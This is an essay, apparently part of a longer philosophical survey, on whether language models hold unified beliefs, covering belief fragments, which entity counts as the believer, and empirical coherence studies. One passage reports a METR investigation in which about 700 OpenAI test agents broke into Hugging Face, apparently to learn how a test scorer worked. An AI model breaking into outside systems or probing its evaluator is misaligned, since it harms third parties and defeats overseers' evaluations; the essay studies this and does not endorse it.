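Belief-desire prediction still works, but only within one condition at a time. In this formula, probabilities but not utilities vary with the condition, so it would need a further change to describe a mind with divided goals.

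Philosophers who accept fragments disagree about what a divided person believes. Stalnaker held that someone believes a thing if at least one of her belief states entails it, so the witness believes that the culprit had a beard and also that he didn't. Elga and Rayo reject this view. They would attribute an ordinary belief only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour people associate with it. The witness may then have no ordinary belief about the beard, even though the table accurately predicts what she will do.

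Fragments last only if they are partly protected from new evidence. Egan points out that if every fragment absorbed everything a person learned, the fragments would become more and more alike. He has also argued, as Cherniak did, that divisions can keep errors from spreading, which helps a mind with an unreliable source of beliefs. So even a more capable agent might have good reason to keep some of its divisions rather than update every fragment at once, for example if it reads many dubious web pages.

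People can fail to use what they know without having divided minds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that a poor chess player can take both the rules and the position into account and still choose the worse of two moves, because he fails to work out what follows from them. The rules and the position settle which move is better, so the fragment account wrongly implies that he lost track of one of them while deciding. A more capable player would see the better move without being any more unified.

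### When an extra fragment is worth adding

Fragments also make it too easy to explain behaviour after the event. If the witness picks a clean-shaven man from her next line-up, an observer can say that a third fragment guided her that day. An observer who can add fragments freely could explain any behaviour this way, including behaviour that no beliefs produced. Egan accepts that fragment theories need constraints to prevent this, and he regards finding them as urgent.

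Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that the problem is fatal. A defender of fragments can say that a person who believes something will act on it whenever the fragment containing it is active. But Norby finds no account of a fragment's being active except that it is guiding what the person does, which reduces the defender's claim to saying that people act on a belief when they are acting on it.

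The defender could make a weaker claim, that anyone who believes something acts on it in some circumstances. Norby replies that this is also true of things people don't believe. Suppose a woman says that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. Her friend knows that the tooth isn't gold, but goes along with the description to keep the conversation moving. In that conversation, he acts on something he doesn't believe.

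Language models make this objection more pressing, because they will go along with almost any premise if asked. But belief and mere acceptance can still lead to different behaviour. The friend would drop the gold tooth as soon as money depended on it. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen, except when Smith and colleagues told it only to pretend. An observer can therefore check whether the behaviour continues once the reason for going along with a premise disappears.

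Norby also doubts that fragments match any real division in the mind. Whether a person recalls something depends on cues, and two memories in the same memory system can have different cues. A person might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may bring the first two beliefs to mind without the third. Norby argues that once psychologists know which cues bring up which beliefs, they can predict what the person will do without mentioning fragments. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* describes the resulting dilemma: fragments risk being "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

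Elga and Rayo respond that the conditions in a table should be fine enough to capture as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to keep the table systematic. They don't require its rows to match modules, because they want to allow that creatures with very different internal structures can have the same information. Their standard for choosing conditions is reasonable, but it doesn't specify when an observer should stop adding rows.

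New cases can help with that. Suppose the witness has looked at 20 line-ups and helped with 20 sketches, responding one way to every line-up and another way to every sketch. A single belief fits only 20 of the 40 results. Two fragments fit all 40, and so do 40 fragments with one task each, but only the two-fragment account predicts that she will pick a bearded man from the next line-up. The Tuesday fragment should likewise have to predict what happens on a later Tuesday.

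A fragment is most useful when the beliefs in it switch together. Suppose the robot's live road feed also lists a tunnel as closed, and the town guide lists it as open. An engineer who has only seen the robot deal with the bridge can predict that it will tell customers the tunnel is open and then drive around it. She couldn't predict this from a rule about the bridge alone. If ten beliefs switch together, she can use one to predict the other nine. But if each has its own cue, as in Norby's example of the octopus, she has to learn ten cues, and grouping the beliefs doesn't help her. Norby's objection succeeds against fragments whose beliefs have separate cues, but it is much weaker against those whose beliefs reliably switch together.

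### Candidates for the believer in a language model

Egan leaves open how much division a single agent can survive. He imagines a case so extreme that we might speak of one agent by day and another at night, both using the same body. The same difficulty comes up in ordinary use of language models, because thousands of conversations can share one set of weights. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several views on which entity, if any, has the beliefs.

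David Chalmers asks a closely related question in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He wants a candidate that processes what users type and produces the replies, lasts through a conversation, and forms a single system. Its beliefs and desires should also be coherent and match the ones it appears to have. Goldstein and Lederman, as interpretationists, look instead for whatever an observer can predict best with a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, provided that she doesn't divide the system too finely. This proviso is needed for the same reason as the limit on adding fragments. A single sentence is nearly always coherent, so an observer who could count every sentence as a separate believer would never find disunity.

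| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The architecture and weights | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Hardware | The machines that run the model | One conversation can use several machines, and one machine can run many conversations |
| Instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | Its character can change partway through |
| Thread | The whole conversation, even if one model takes over from another | The new model may represent the conversation differently |
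| Persona | A stable character that a model can adopt | It may last for only part of a conversation, or appear in many that share no memories |

Chalmers rejects the model partly because it is an abstract function, which doesn't change as a conversation goes on. Goldstein and Lederman reject it because no one set of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well enough. The hardware is concrete, but a company may process one message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, on machines that are also handling other people's conversations.

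Derek Shiller's work suggests why hardware is a poor starting point. An investigator can pick out a physical system and ask whether it is organised like a mind, or look for that organisation first and then find out which machines produce it. Beckmann and Butlin think the second approach is more promising because no single machine corresponds neatly to a conversation, and this approach leads them to choose the instance. Chalmers prefers the thread because some products switch models mid-conversation, and he wants the user to have been talking to one thing throughout.

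### How much carries over between steps

Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that the successive steps in which a model produces text have too little in common psychologically for anything to persist through them. A person's memories, intentions and character last from one moment to the next, but Birch thinks that only the transcript and an abstract similarity of weights connect a language model's steps. He calls the apparent conversation partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

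Beckmann and Butlin answer him with an account of how models use attention, the mechanism that moves information between different positions in a text. Each small piece of text, or token, passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, several attention heads compute two lists of numbers for the token. One list, the key, works like an index entry, and the other, the value, carries the content. The computer stores both. When a later token reaches the same layer, each head computes a query for it and compares this query with the stored keys. The head then adds up the stored values, giving more weight to positions whose keys fit the query better:

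output = *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*v*<sub>n</sub>

In the standard design, the weight *w*<sub>i</sub> is proportional to exp(*q* · *k*<sub>i</sub> / √*d*), where *q* is the query, *k*<sub>i</sub> is the key at position *i*, and *d* is the length of each list.

Beckmann and Butlin call these links between positions attention streams. At token 101 in Meta's Llama 3 70B, they count 64,000 streams, from 8 heads in each of 80 layers, with each head drawing on 100 earlier positions. Each stream carries 128 numbers, for a total of about 8.2 million. Beckmann and Butlin describe the model as at least 20 times smaller than frontier systems.

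They argue that some of what the streams carry resembles a belief or an intention. In an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude had to add a rhyming line to "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A pattern of activation representing "rabbit" was present before Claude began the second line. As Claude wrote, attention carried this pattern forward, and the pattern steered each word choice towards the rhyme.

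The streams contain 8.2 million numbers, but anyone with the weights and the list of 100 tokens can recompute them almost exactly. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the list takes at most about 1,700 bits to write down. Companies usually recompute the numbers when a conversation moves to another server, as Beckmann and Butlin explain. Birch could therefore say that he was right about what connects the steps, since the transcript and the weights are enough to recover everything else.

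But Birch would have to give up the claim that the connection is thin. If the text and the weights together can restore a half-finished plan to end a line with "rabbit", they preserve a good deal more than the words on the screen. Later steps also use the results of earlier ones, which is much of what we expect from memory. Beckmann and Butlin have a good case that a belief or an intention could last through a conversation, but Birch is mainly interested in consciousness, and a lasting plan doesn't settle whether anything is conscious of it.

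Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread because of the same mechanism. One model cannot use another's stored keys and values, so a model that takes over a conversation has to read the transcript and build its own. If the switch came just after "His hunger", the new model might plan a different rhyme and write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit." Assuming representationalism, they conclude that the conversation would contain two minds, one after the other. For an interpretationist, the switch should matter only if it makes the conversation harder to predict, and two similar models might count as one believer.

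### Characters as believers

An instance can change character even if the model stays the same. Beckmann and Butlin describe conversations that gradually lead a model away from its usual role as a helpful assistant until it claims to be conscious. Chalmers calls this character Aura, because he regularly receives emails from people who believe they have met something like it. The beliefs and desires that predict the assistant's behavior are poor predictors of Aura's.

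They suggest two ways to treat such characters as believers. A mind could be the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active, so that a change from the assistant to Aura replaces one believer with another. Or it could be whatever in the model produces a given persona, across all the conversations where that persona appears. Suppose a user grows attached to Aura, loses his account, and gets the same model to play Aura in a new conversation. On the first view he has met somebody new, while on the second he has found the same Aura again, though she remembers nothing about him.

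When a human's personality changes, we usually say that one person has changed. The railway worker Phineas Gage became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his frontal lobe, and people said he was "no longer Gage", but few would take this literally. Beckmann and Butlin reply that we rely on the continuity of Gage's body, which has no clear counterpart in a language model. They admit that memory is a bigger problem. Gage kept his memories, and Aura can likewise use everything the assistant stored earlier in the conversation, so on their view she would begin to exist already connected to someone else's past.

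A persona that spans many conversations can also contradict itself. One user might convince Aura that a recent event happened while another convinces her of something incompatible with it. If there is only one Aura, she believes both. Beckmann and Butlin find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the different beliefs. But a person normally remembers her earlier opinion and can see that she has changed her mind. No information passes between Aura's two conversations, so nothing in either could reveal the conflict.

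Personas are useful for prediction only if they are few and recur. If a model's characters blended into one another without limit, an observer could invent a new one for every awkward reply, just as he could invent a Tuesday fragment for the witness. Beckmann and Butlin's main evidence against such blending is that researchers can find activation patterns that shift a model's character across many unrelated subjects, and that models seem to settle into a few such characters. They call the idea that characters have natural boundaries a hypothesis and say their evidence for it is partial. They also distinguish a persona from a shallow role, such as an assistant's impression of Charles Darwin, which resembles the friend's acceptance of the gold tooth.

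Developers are trying to make the helpful assistant the only character that users meet. If they succeeded completely, Beckmann and Butlin's second proposal would imply one mind per model. This kind of unity need not depend on capability, since a developer could produce it in a weak model by training its character more thoroughly.

What counts as one believer also matters to anyone who wants to treat AI systems well. In *Individuating Artificial Moral Patients* (2025), Christopher Register asks which entities in these systems could have interests of their own. Following Register, Beckmann and Butlin say that an entity without some baseline of coherence among its desires or values has no coherent interests, and it is hard to say what would benefit or harm it. Suppose a model asks to continue in half its conversations and to stop in the other half. No single policy would give the model what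 it wants, but a company could easily respect the request made in each conversation.

Having interests can't require very coherent preferences, because people often want incompatible things. A man who wants both to stay in his job and to leave it can still have an interest in not breaking his leg. Beckmann and Butlin think that if anything in a language model has interests, a persona is a likely candidate, because coherent preferences are part of what defines a persona. An instance may not keep the same preferences to the end of a conversation.

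### Twelve hundred agents

When a system consists of many instances, the group might also hold beliefs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, but it is not obvious whose motive this was.

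Suppose, for simplicity, that all the agents ran on the same model. If an observer credited the model with a desire to join in, she would be right about 700 agents and wrong about 500, a success rate of 58%, which is not much better than tossing a coin. But the numbers alone don't show that the agents wanted different things, because the other 500 may have had the same desire without knowing there was anything to join.

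Crediting each agent with its own beliefs and desires avoids this problem, because agents that had read different messages could have had different beliefs. This approach may still leave something out if the agents depended on one another. List and Pettit's flood board could count as a believer because it had a way of reaching conclusions and its members acted on them. A large number of messages doesn't show that these agents had anything similar. Better evidence would be one agent taking over a task that another had given up, for the sake of the common goal. An observer who attributed the goal to the group would expect this, while one who knew only what each agent wanted for itself might not.

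The 700 agents look like many minds on Beckmann and Butlin's account, because attention streams run only within an instance. The agents could pass each other only messages and files, so Birch's description of a thin connection fits the group much better than a single conversation. An interpretationist could still count the group as a believer, since members of a human committee also have to rely on words. To decide whether to do so, she would need to know what each agent had read before it joined or held back, and whether the group's supposed goal predicts anything that 700 separate goals do not.

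## Whether behaviour fits a single set of beliefs better as models improve

An observer can run the same kind of test on a single model. If one set of beliefs guides everything the model does, she should be able to predict some of its answers from the others. If more capable models are also more unified, her predictions should be more accurate for them. Several research groups have tried this or something close to it. Some report that capable models are more coherent than weak ones, while others find them just as incoherent, or more so. But they use "coherent" to mean several different things, and a model can be coherent in one sense without being coherent in the others.

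### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran the most direct test. They described a case to a language model, such as a 70-year-old man's medical history and habits, and asked about it in 16 separate prompts. Three prompts asked how likely he was to have chronic kidney disease, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat unlikely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One simply asked whether to screen him, and the rest came in matched groups of three, like this one:

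- Screen him if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen him, given that missing a real case costs four times as much as an unnecessary screening.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't.

If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet gains 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 20%. All three prompts should therefore lead to the same choice.

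Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. They interpreted *z* as the model's degree of belief that the man had the disease. If *P* is the probability that the model decides to screen him, their equation is

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* + *β* ln(*z* / (1 − *z*))

They fitted *α* and *β* separately for each decision prompt but required *β* to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes screening more likely. Without a restriction like this, an observer could make one number fit any behaviour, just as she could by adding fragments freely.

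A larger *β* means a sharper switch from one choice to the other. Suppose two models both switch at *z* = 0.2, but with different values of *β*. They will decide to screen with these probabilities:

| Degree of belief *z* | Model with *β* = 5 | Model with *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 63% |

An observer who knows *z* can predict the choices of the model with the larger *β* much better.

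The experiment tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5.6 Terra. Each answered questions about 500 patients, 500 moments in games of Werewolf and 500 comparisons from social-science experiments. In Werewolf, players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. For each comparison, the model predicted which of two experimental conditions would produce the higher average result.

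On held-out cases, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from a model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. Concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, was about 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models, where guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in these models' answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and the order of the scores roughly followed general capability.

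For the best models, the equation also worked in a domain that wasn't used to fit it, while for weaker ones it became much less accurate. Weaker models also switched at different points depending on the wording, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder argue that such a model may still have one belief but turn it into choices differently in different settings. That seems fair, since a person can think rain is likely and still dislike betting on it. The effects of wording had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

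The researchers also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, so that decisions could depend on something the stated probability left out. The predictions were nearly the same for all nine models in all three domains. If a model worked like the delivery robot, with one belief guiding what it says and another guiding what it chooses, the second number should have improved the predictions a good deal. This is fairly good evidence that the answers about each case did not come from two conflicting beliefs.

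Adding a second number didn't help predict the weaker models' answers either. Those answers were harder to predict, but apparently because they were more random, not because a second belief influenced them. The fit therefore seems to improve with capability mostly because the answers become less noisy, and the weaker models may already have been unified in this narrow sense.

However, the test was unlikely to find the robot's kind of disunity. Every prompt contained all the evidence about the case, so no part of the model could lack information that another part had. Two doctors who have never met will usually agree about a patient if they read the same notes. Every question had only two possible answers, such as ill or not ill, and every decision took one reply. Each belief also applied to only one domain. The best models turn beliefs into choices in much the same way in Werewolf as in medicine,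 but no move in Werewolf depends on whether a particular patient is ill.

### One belief per model or one per conversation

The same researchers also looked at whether a belief belongs to a model's weights or to an instance. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about 30 cases in each domain, five times per case, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time, which produced 750 answers per model in each domain. About half the variance in the answers about a case was between pieces of reasoning.

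For example, suppose the averages for different pieces of reasoning have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and answers following the same piece of reasoning also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The share is then 10² / (10² + 10²) = 50%.

All five pieces of reasoning started from the same text, so they differed only because the software picks words at random. These differences are noise to somebody trying to predict the weights. But once an instance has written that the patient's age is a serious risk, those words stay in its context and affect everything it writes afterwards, so anyone trying to predict that instance should count them as part of what it believes. Smolin and Wilder found that answers following one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers following another, but that answers following the same reasoning were better predictors. The weights seem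 to make a range of beliefs likely, and each instance settles somewhere in that range. The experiment tested only two models, so it can't show whether this changes with capability.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports a similar difference between conversations in its tests of three rules of probability. The probabilities of a set of outcomes should add up to 100% if exactly one of them must happen. A broad claim should be at least as probable as a narrower one that it includes. An event should have the same probability however it is described. Models frequently broke all three rules when researchers asked the questions in separate conversations, but the stronger models mostly kept them within a single conversation.

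An instance can read its earlier answers and make the next one fit, much as the flood board can when it takes its questions in order, so its consistency doesn't show that the weights support a consistent set of probabilities. Inconsistency between conversations can come from noise alone, even if the weights do support a consistent set. Suppose a model's estimates for three outcomes average 50%, 30% and 20%, and each estimate scatters independently by 5 points. The total will scatter by √3 × 5, or about 9 points, so it will often miss 100% even though the averages add up to it. Researchers can separate this noise from real conflict by averaging many answers to each question before they check whether the averages follow the rules of probability.

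According to Smolin and Wilder, Chacha Chen and colleagues also found in 2026 that models' stated probabilities break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder point out that people's do too. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models broke some rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones. That work found no such improvement in how well models' beliefs about abstract propositions followed Bayes' theorem, which specifies how far new evidence should move a probability.

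*From Prompts to Posteriors* finds that models of various families and release years could not update accurately unless they first reasoned in writing. Poor updating by itself is neither noise nor disunity, because a model can have one set of beliefs and still calculate badly, like Schwarz's chess player, who has all the relevant facts and still picks the worse move.

### Stated beliefs and chosen actions

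A conflict between what a model tells people and what it does would be closer to the delivery robot's conflict. Arka Pal and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' stated beliefs were inconsistent with their actions, as Smolin and Wilder note. Khurram Yamin and colleagues developed a way to test for this inconsistency in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026).

Suppose a doctor gives two patients the same 20% chance of heart disease but orders tests for only one. If she does this with hundreds of pairs, and the patients she tests turn out to be ill more often, her choices reflect something her stated probabilities leave out. If the stated probability were her whole belief, an observer who knew it would learn nothing more about a patient's health from her decision to test.

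On heart data, an estimate of this leftover information fell from 0.145 for a GPT model on its minimal setting to 0.075 on its high setting. Another measure, averaged over a group of tests, fell only from 6.2% to 4.9%, with wide margins of error. Smolin and Wilder found very little leftover information in their most capable models, less than 5% in relative terms. Their test was easier to pass, because they inferred each belief from all 16 answers, including the decisions. But they also found that the best models' stated probabilities alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

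If the probabilities a model states reliably differed from those its choices imply, that would be evidence that separate beliefs guide its statements and its choices. But rounding can also produce a gap when the model has only one belief. A model might state 20% whether its estimate is nearer 17% or 23%, and still use the more precise estimate to decide.

A model can also break the rules of probability while its statements and actions stay consistent with each other. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* makes this point in general terms. A simple example is a man who gives each of three horses a 40% chance of winning the same race. His probabilities add up to 120%, which is impossible, but if he bets accordingly, an observer can use them to predict every bet. The same models can therefore do badly on tests of probability and well on Smolin and Wilder's test.

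### Beliefs under pressure

In the studies described so far, no one argued with the models. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five well-established claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used 20 tactics in a row, including appeals to friendship and the argument that a system trained on text can't really know anything. None offered evidence about the claim itself.

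All eight models tested in October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship that had worked before and found fault with the arguments. But they too eventually gave way, usually after conceding an abstract point about knowledge and then applying it to the claim.

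Sokol and colleagues used a low standard for giving way. They counted suspending judgement as well as accepting the false claim, and they marked a turn as a failure if the model gave way in any of five runs. A model that gives way at a particular turn in only 20% of runs has a 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67% chance of failing that turn. They note that the marks don't record how often models gave way. They didn't try the same tactics on people, so it is unclear how much firmer a person would be.

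The experiment measures persistence. A person who changes their mind whenever someone argues with them may still be consistent at every moment, so a lack of persistence isn't in itself disunity. As with Gemini's claim to be Qwen, the results are relevant to disunity only if we treat the weights as the believer.

In one conversation GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, then described ships receding without dipping below the horizon and a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. Several claims changed together, as they would in a fragment, but GPT-4o may only have been playing along. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they accept that unannounced pretence could remain. One way to check would be to ask, later in the same conversation, for help with a trip from Santiago to Sydney. If the model suggests the usual direct flight across the southern Pacific, which makes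 no sense on the common flat-Earth map, its flat-Earth claims have little effect on its answers about other topics.

The newer models' resistance may also be weak evidence about capability in general. OpenAI has reported training GPT-5 to flatter and defer to users less, and a developer could presumably train a weaker model to resist in the same way.

### Preferences and forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested goals instead of beliefs. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

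In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle of preferences, the kind that a money pump exploits. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight ways to choose between three pairs are cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility scale to each model's choices. On their scale, each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

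Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model prefers the better one 84% of the time. The variances absorb the noise, and the averages give a single ranking. This ranking predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also valued a gamble more nearly at the average of its prizes, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires. In free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

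This is some of the best evidence for unity, because one scale fits outcomes ranging from pets to property law fairly well. But the method would miss some conflicts, because Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. If a model reliably preferred the parrot in one order and the property right in the other, it would look indifferent. They also report that larger models were more consistent across framings, which suggests that such conflicts become rarer.

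A forced choice also can't show that an agent has no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this objection on Mazeika and colleagues' inference that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it answered "No preference" for every pair of countries.

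The forced choice alone doesn't explain the ranking. If GPT-4o were simply indifferent, its choices should have split evenly between countries once the order of the options was balanced, and they didn't. It may have had a slight lean that showed only when it had to choose, or it may have learned to say that lives are equal while still ranking them. Only the second would be a conflict between what it professes and what it chooses. Thornley's test for indifference, which slightly improves one option, would help to tell the two apart. An agent that values lives equally should save eleven people in one country rather than ten in another, whichever countries they are. The challenge concerns GPT-4o's ranking of countries and does little to weaken the main finding that preferences fit one scale better in larger models.

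Khan and colleagues have broader evidence that format matters. They gave 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with most of the randomness in word choice removed. On a scale from 0 to 1, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of a phrase often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human answers to the same survey. When the models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking for reasons before the rating changed some results even more.

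There is too little randomness for noise to explain shifts of this size. They could reflect disunity, if different formats draw on different opinions, or a habit of answering, such as a tendency to pick the first option. Such a habit would push answers the same way whatever the question, while the effect of conflicting opinions would depend on the subject. These models are also much older than GPT-5.6 Terra, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that some effects of wording fade as models improve.

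### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

*The Hot Mess of AI* seems to point the other way, because it finds that larger models are sometimes less coherent. Its measure of incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is

variance / (bias² + variance)

where the denominator is the model's total error. If the right answer to a question is C and a model chooses B in all 30 attempts, its error is entirely bias and its incoherence is 0. If its answers scatter around the right one with no consistent lean, its error is entirely variance and its incoherence is 1.

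*The Hot Mess of AI* tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all of which it describes as frontier models of summer 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance.

The researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer attempts were more incoherent even though they were about as accurate. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore can't fully explain the result. One reader had objected that it was obvious, since models reason longer on harder questions and make more random mistakes on them.

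Results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of their error.

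This mostly measures noise. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, as noise does, while the bias stayed the same. Some of the variance may come from the sample questions shown at the start of each attempt, which differed between attempts in the science and general-knowledge tests. A stable conflict like the delivery robot's would count as bias.

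The critic who gave the example of a system with almost no error, nearly all of it random, didn't see why its high score should reassure anyone that it wouldn't pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system seemed much better to have, because it would not pursue the same wrong goal in every instance or for very long. He added that developers work hard to reduce total error but make no real effort to control how that error divides into bias and variance.

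He is right that errors which differ between instances are less likely to be part of a common plan. But *The Hot Mess of AI* compares separate attempts, so it can't show that a single attempt lacks a consistent aim. In Smolin and Wilder's branching test, instances that started from the same text settled on different beliefs and then tended to keep them. Their final answers would vary even though each instance was fairly consistent with itself.

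### How one model can look both coherent and incoherent

The two main studies divide by different things. *The Hot Mess of AI* compares a model's noise with its total error, while Smolin and Wilder in effect compare it with how much the model's answers differ from case to case. Suppose two models estimate the risk of kidney disease for many patients, with these results in percentage points:

| | Capable model | Weak model |
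|---|---|---|
| Spread of its average estimates across patients | 20 | 10 |
| Scatter of repeated estimates for one patient | 5 | 10 |
| Consistent error for each patient | 2 | 20 |
| Variance as a share of error | 25 / (25 + 4) = 86% | 100 / (100 + 400) = 20% |
| Share of the variation in its estimates that a stable belief explains | 400 / (400 + 25) = 94% | 100 / (100 + 100) = 50% |

The capable model separates the patients more clearly than the weak model, scatters less and is closer to the truth. But variance makes up a much larger share of its error, because nearly all of its bias is gone. By this share, it is four times as incoherent as the weak model, even though it is almost twice as predictable by the other measure. Its estimates from separate conversations would also often not add up to 100%, because each still scatters by 5 points.

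So the finding that beliefs predict capable models' behaviour well conflicts little with the finding that these models' remaining errors are mostly random. Together, the studies make it likely that better models are less noisy relative to the differences they detect, less sensitive to some kinds of wording, and more consistent in the preferences they state. They provide much less evidence about disunity, because none of them tracks a single belief across very different kinds of task.

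### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would start with facts that a model has learned in training from sources that disagree. Suppose a ferry used to carry lorries and no longer does. Old travel guides say it takes all vehicles, but port notices say it is closed to lorries. The prompts would never mention the change, so the model would have to rely on what it had learned, whereas the prompts in Smolin and Wilder's experiment always included the evidence.

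The researchers would then test the same belief in very different tasks. In one conversation, a lorry driver on holiday asks about the crossing. In another, an insurer wants an estimate of how much freight the port handles. In a third task, the model spends several hours arranging deliveries to the islands with real booking tools. Nobody asks it about the ferry, but it either books lorries onto the ferry or sends them another way. Smolin and Wilder name tasks beyond single decisions as an important next step.

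With a few hundred such facts, the researchers could estimate one degree of belief from what the model tells people and another from what it does, and see how closely they correlate. Noise would lower the correlation even in a perfectly unified model, so they would need to repeat every task and correct for it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(*R*<sub>speech</sub> × *R*<sub>action</sub>)

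Here *R* is the correlation between two repeats of the same kind of task. If *R* is 0.8 for speech and 0.5 for long jobs, which are likely to be noisier, an observed correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.6 / √0.4 = 0.95, so one belief would be guiding nearly everything. An observed correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.47, which would mean that speech and action often depend on different beliefs, or that something besides belief drives one of them.

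A second stage could help with that ambiguity. The researchers could train the model on a dozen new port notices and see whether its advice to drivers changes along with its bookings. If only the bookings changed, the model would have learned the fact in a form that doesn't affect what it says in conversation.

They would also need to repeat the experiment on models of very different capability, using tasks that no developer had specifically trained for. If greater capability makes a model more unified, the corrected correlation should rise towards 1 as models improve. If it stayed near 0.5 while the noise fell, the better models would be more reliable at each kind of task but no more unified than the weak ones.

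## Whether the inside of a model shares one set of beliefs

Suppose the ferry experiment found a model that tells lorry drivers to take the ferry but never books a lorry onto it. The model might have two conflicting records of the ferry, one behind its advice and one behind its bookings. Or it might have a single correct record and a habit of repeating travel guides. Its behaviour would be the same either way, so researchers would have to look inside. They can do this far more thoroughly with a model than with a person, because they can read every activation, change any of them and run the same conversation again. But they first need to decide what an internal belief would look like.

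### Four standards for an internal belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in detail the four standards that the delivery robot's planner only half met. An internal state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy, which means the state should correctly mark statements as true or false on subjects the model ought to know about. If a model names European capitals almost perfectly, but an internal state marks half the true statements about capitals as false, that state can't help explain the model's good answers.

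Coherence requires an internal state to treat different wordings of the same claim alike and to handle combinations of claims consistently. A state fails this requirement if it marks "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than seven" as false. Uniformity requires the state to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so a state fails if it does this for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities.

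The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the state when it decides what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then shifting its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model switches to the newspaper, it was using that state, but if it still recommends the umbrella, it probably wasn't.

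A state inside a model can meet one standard for belief, such as accuracy, without being a belief. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, and most settled facts are widely accepted, so a state that tracked popular opinion would also look accurate.

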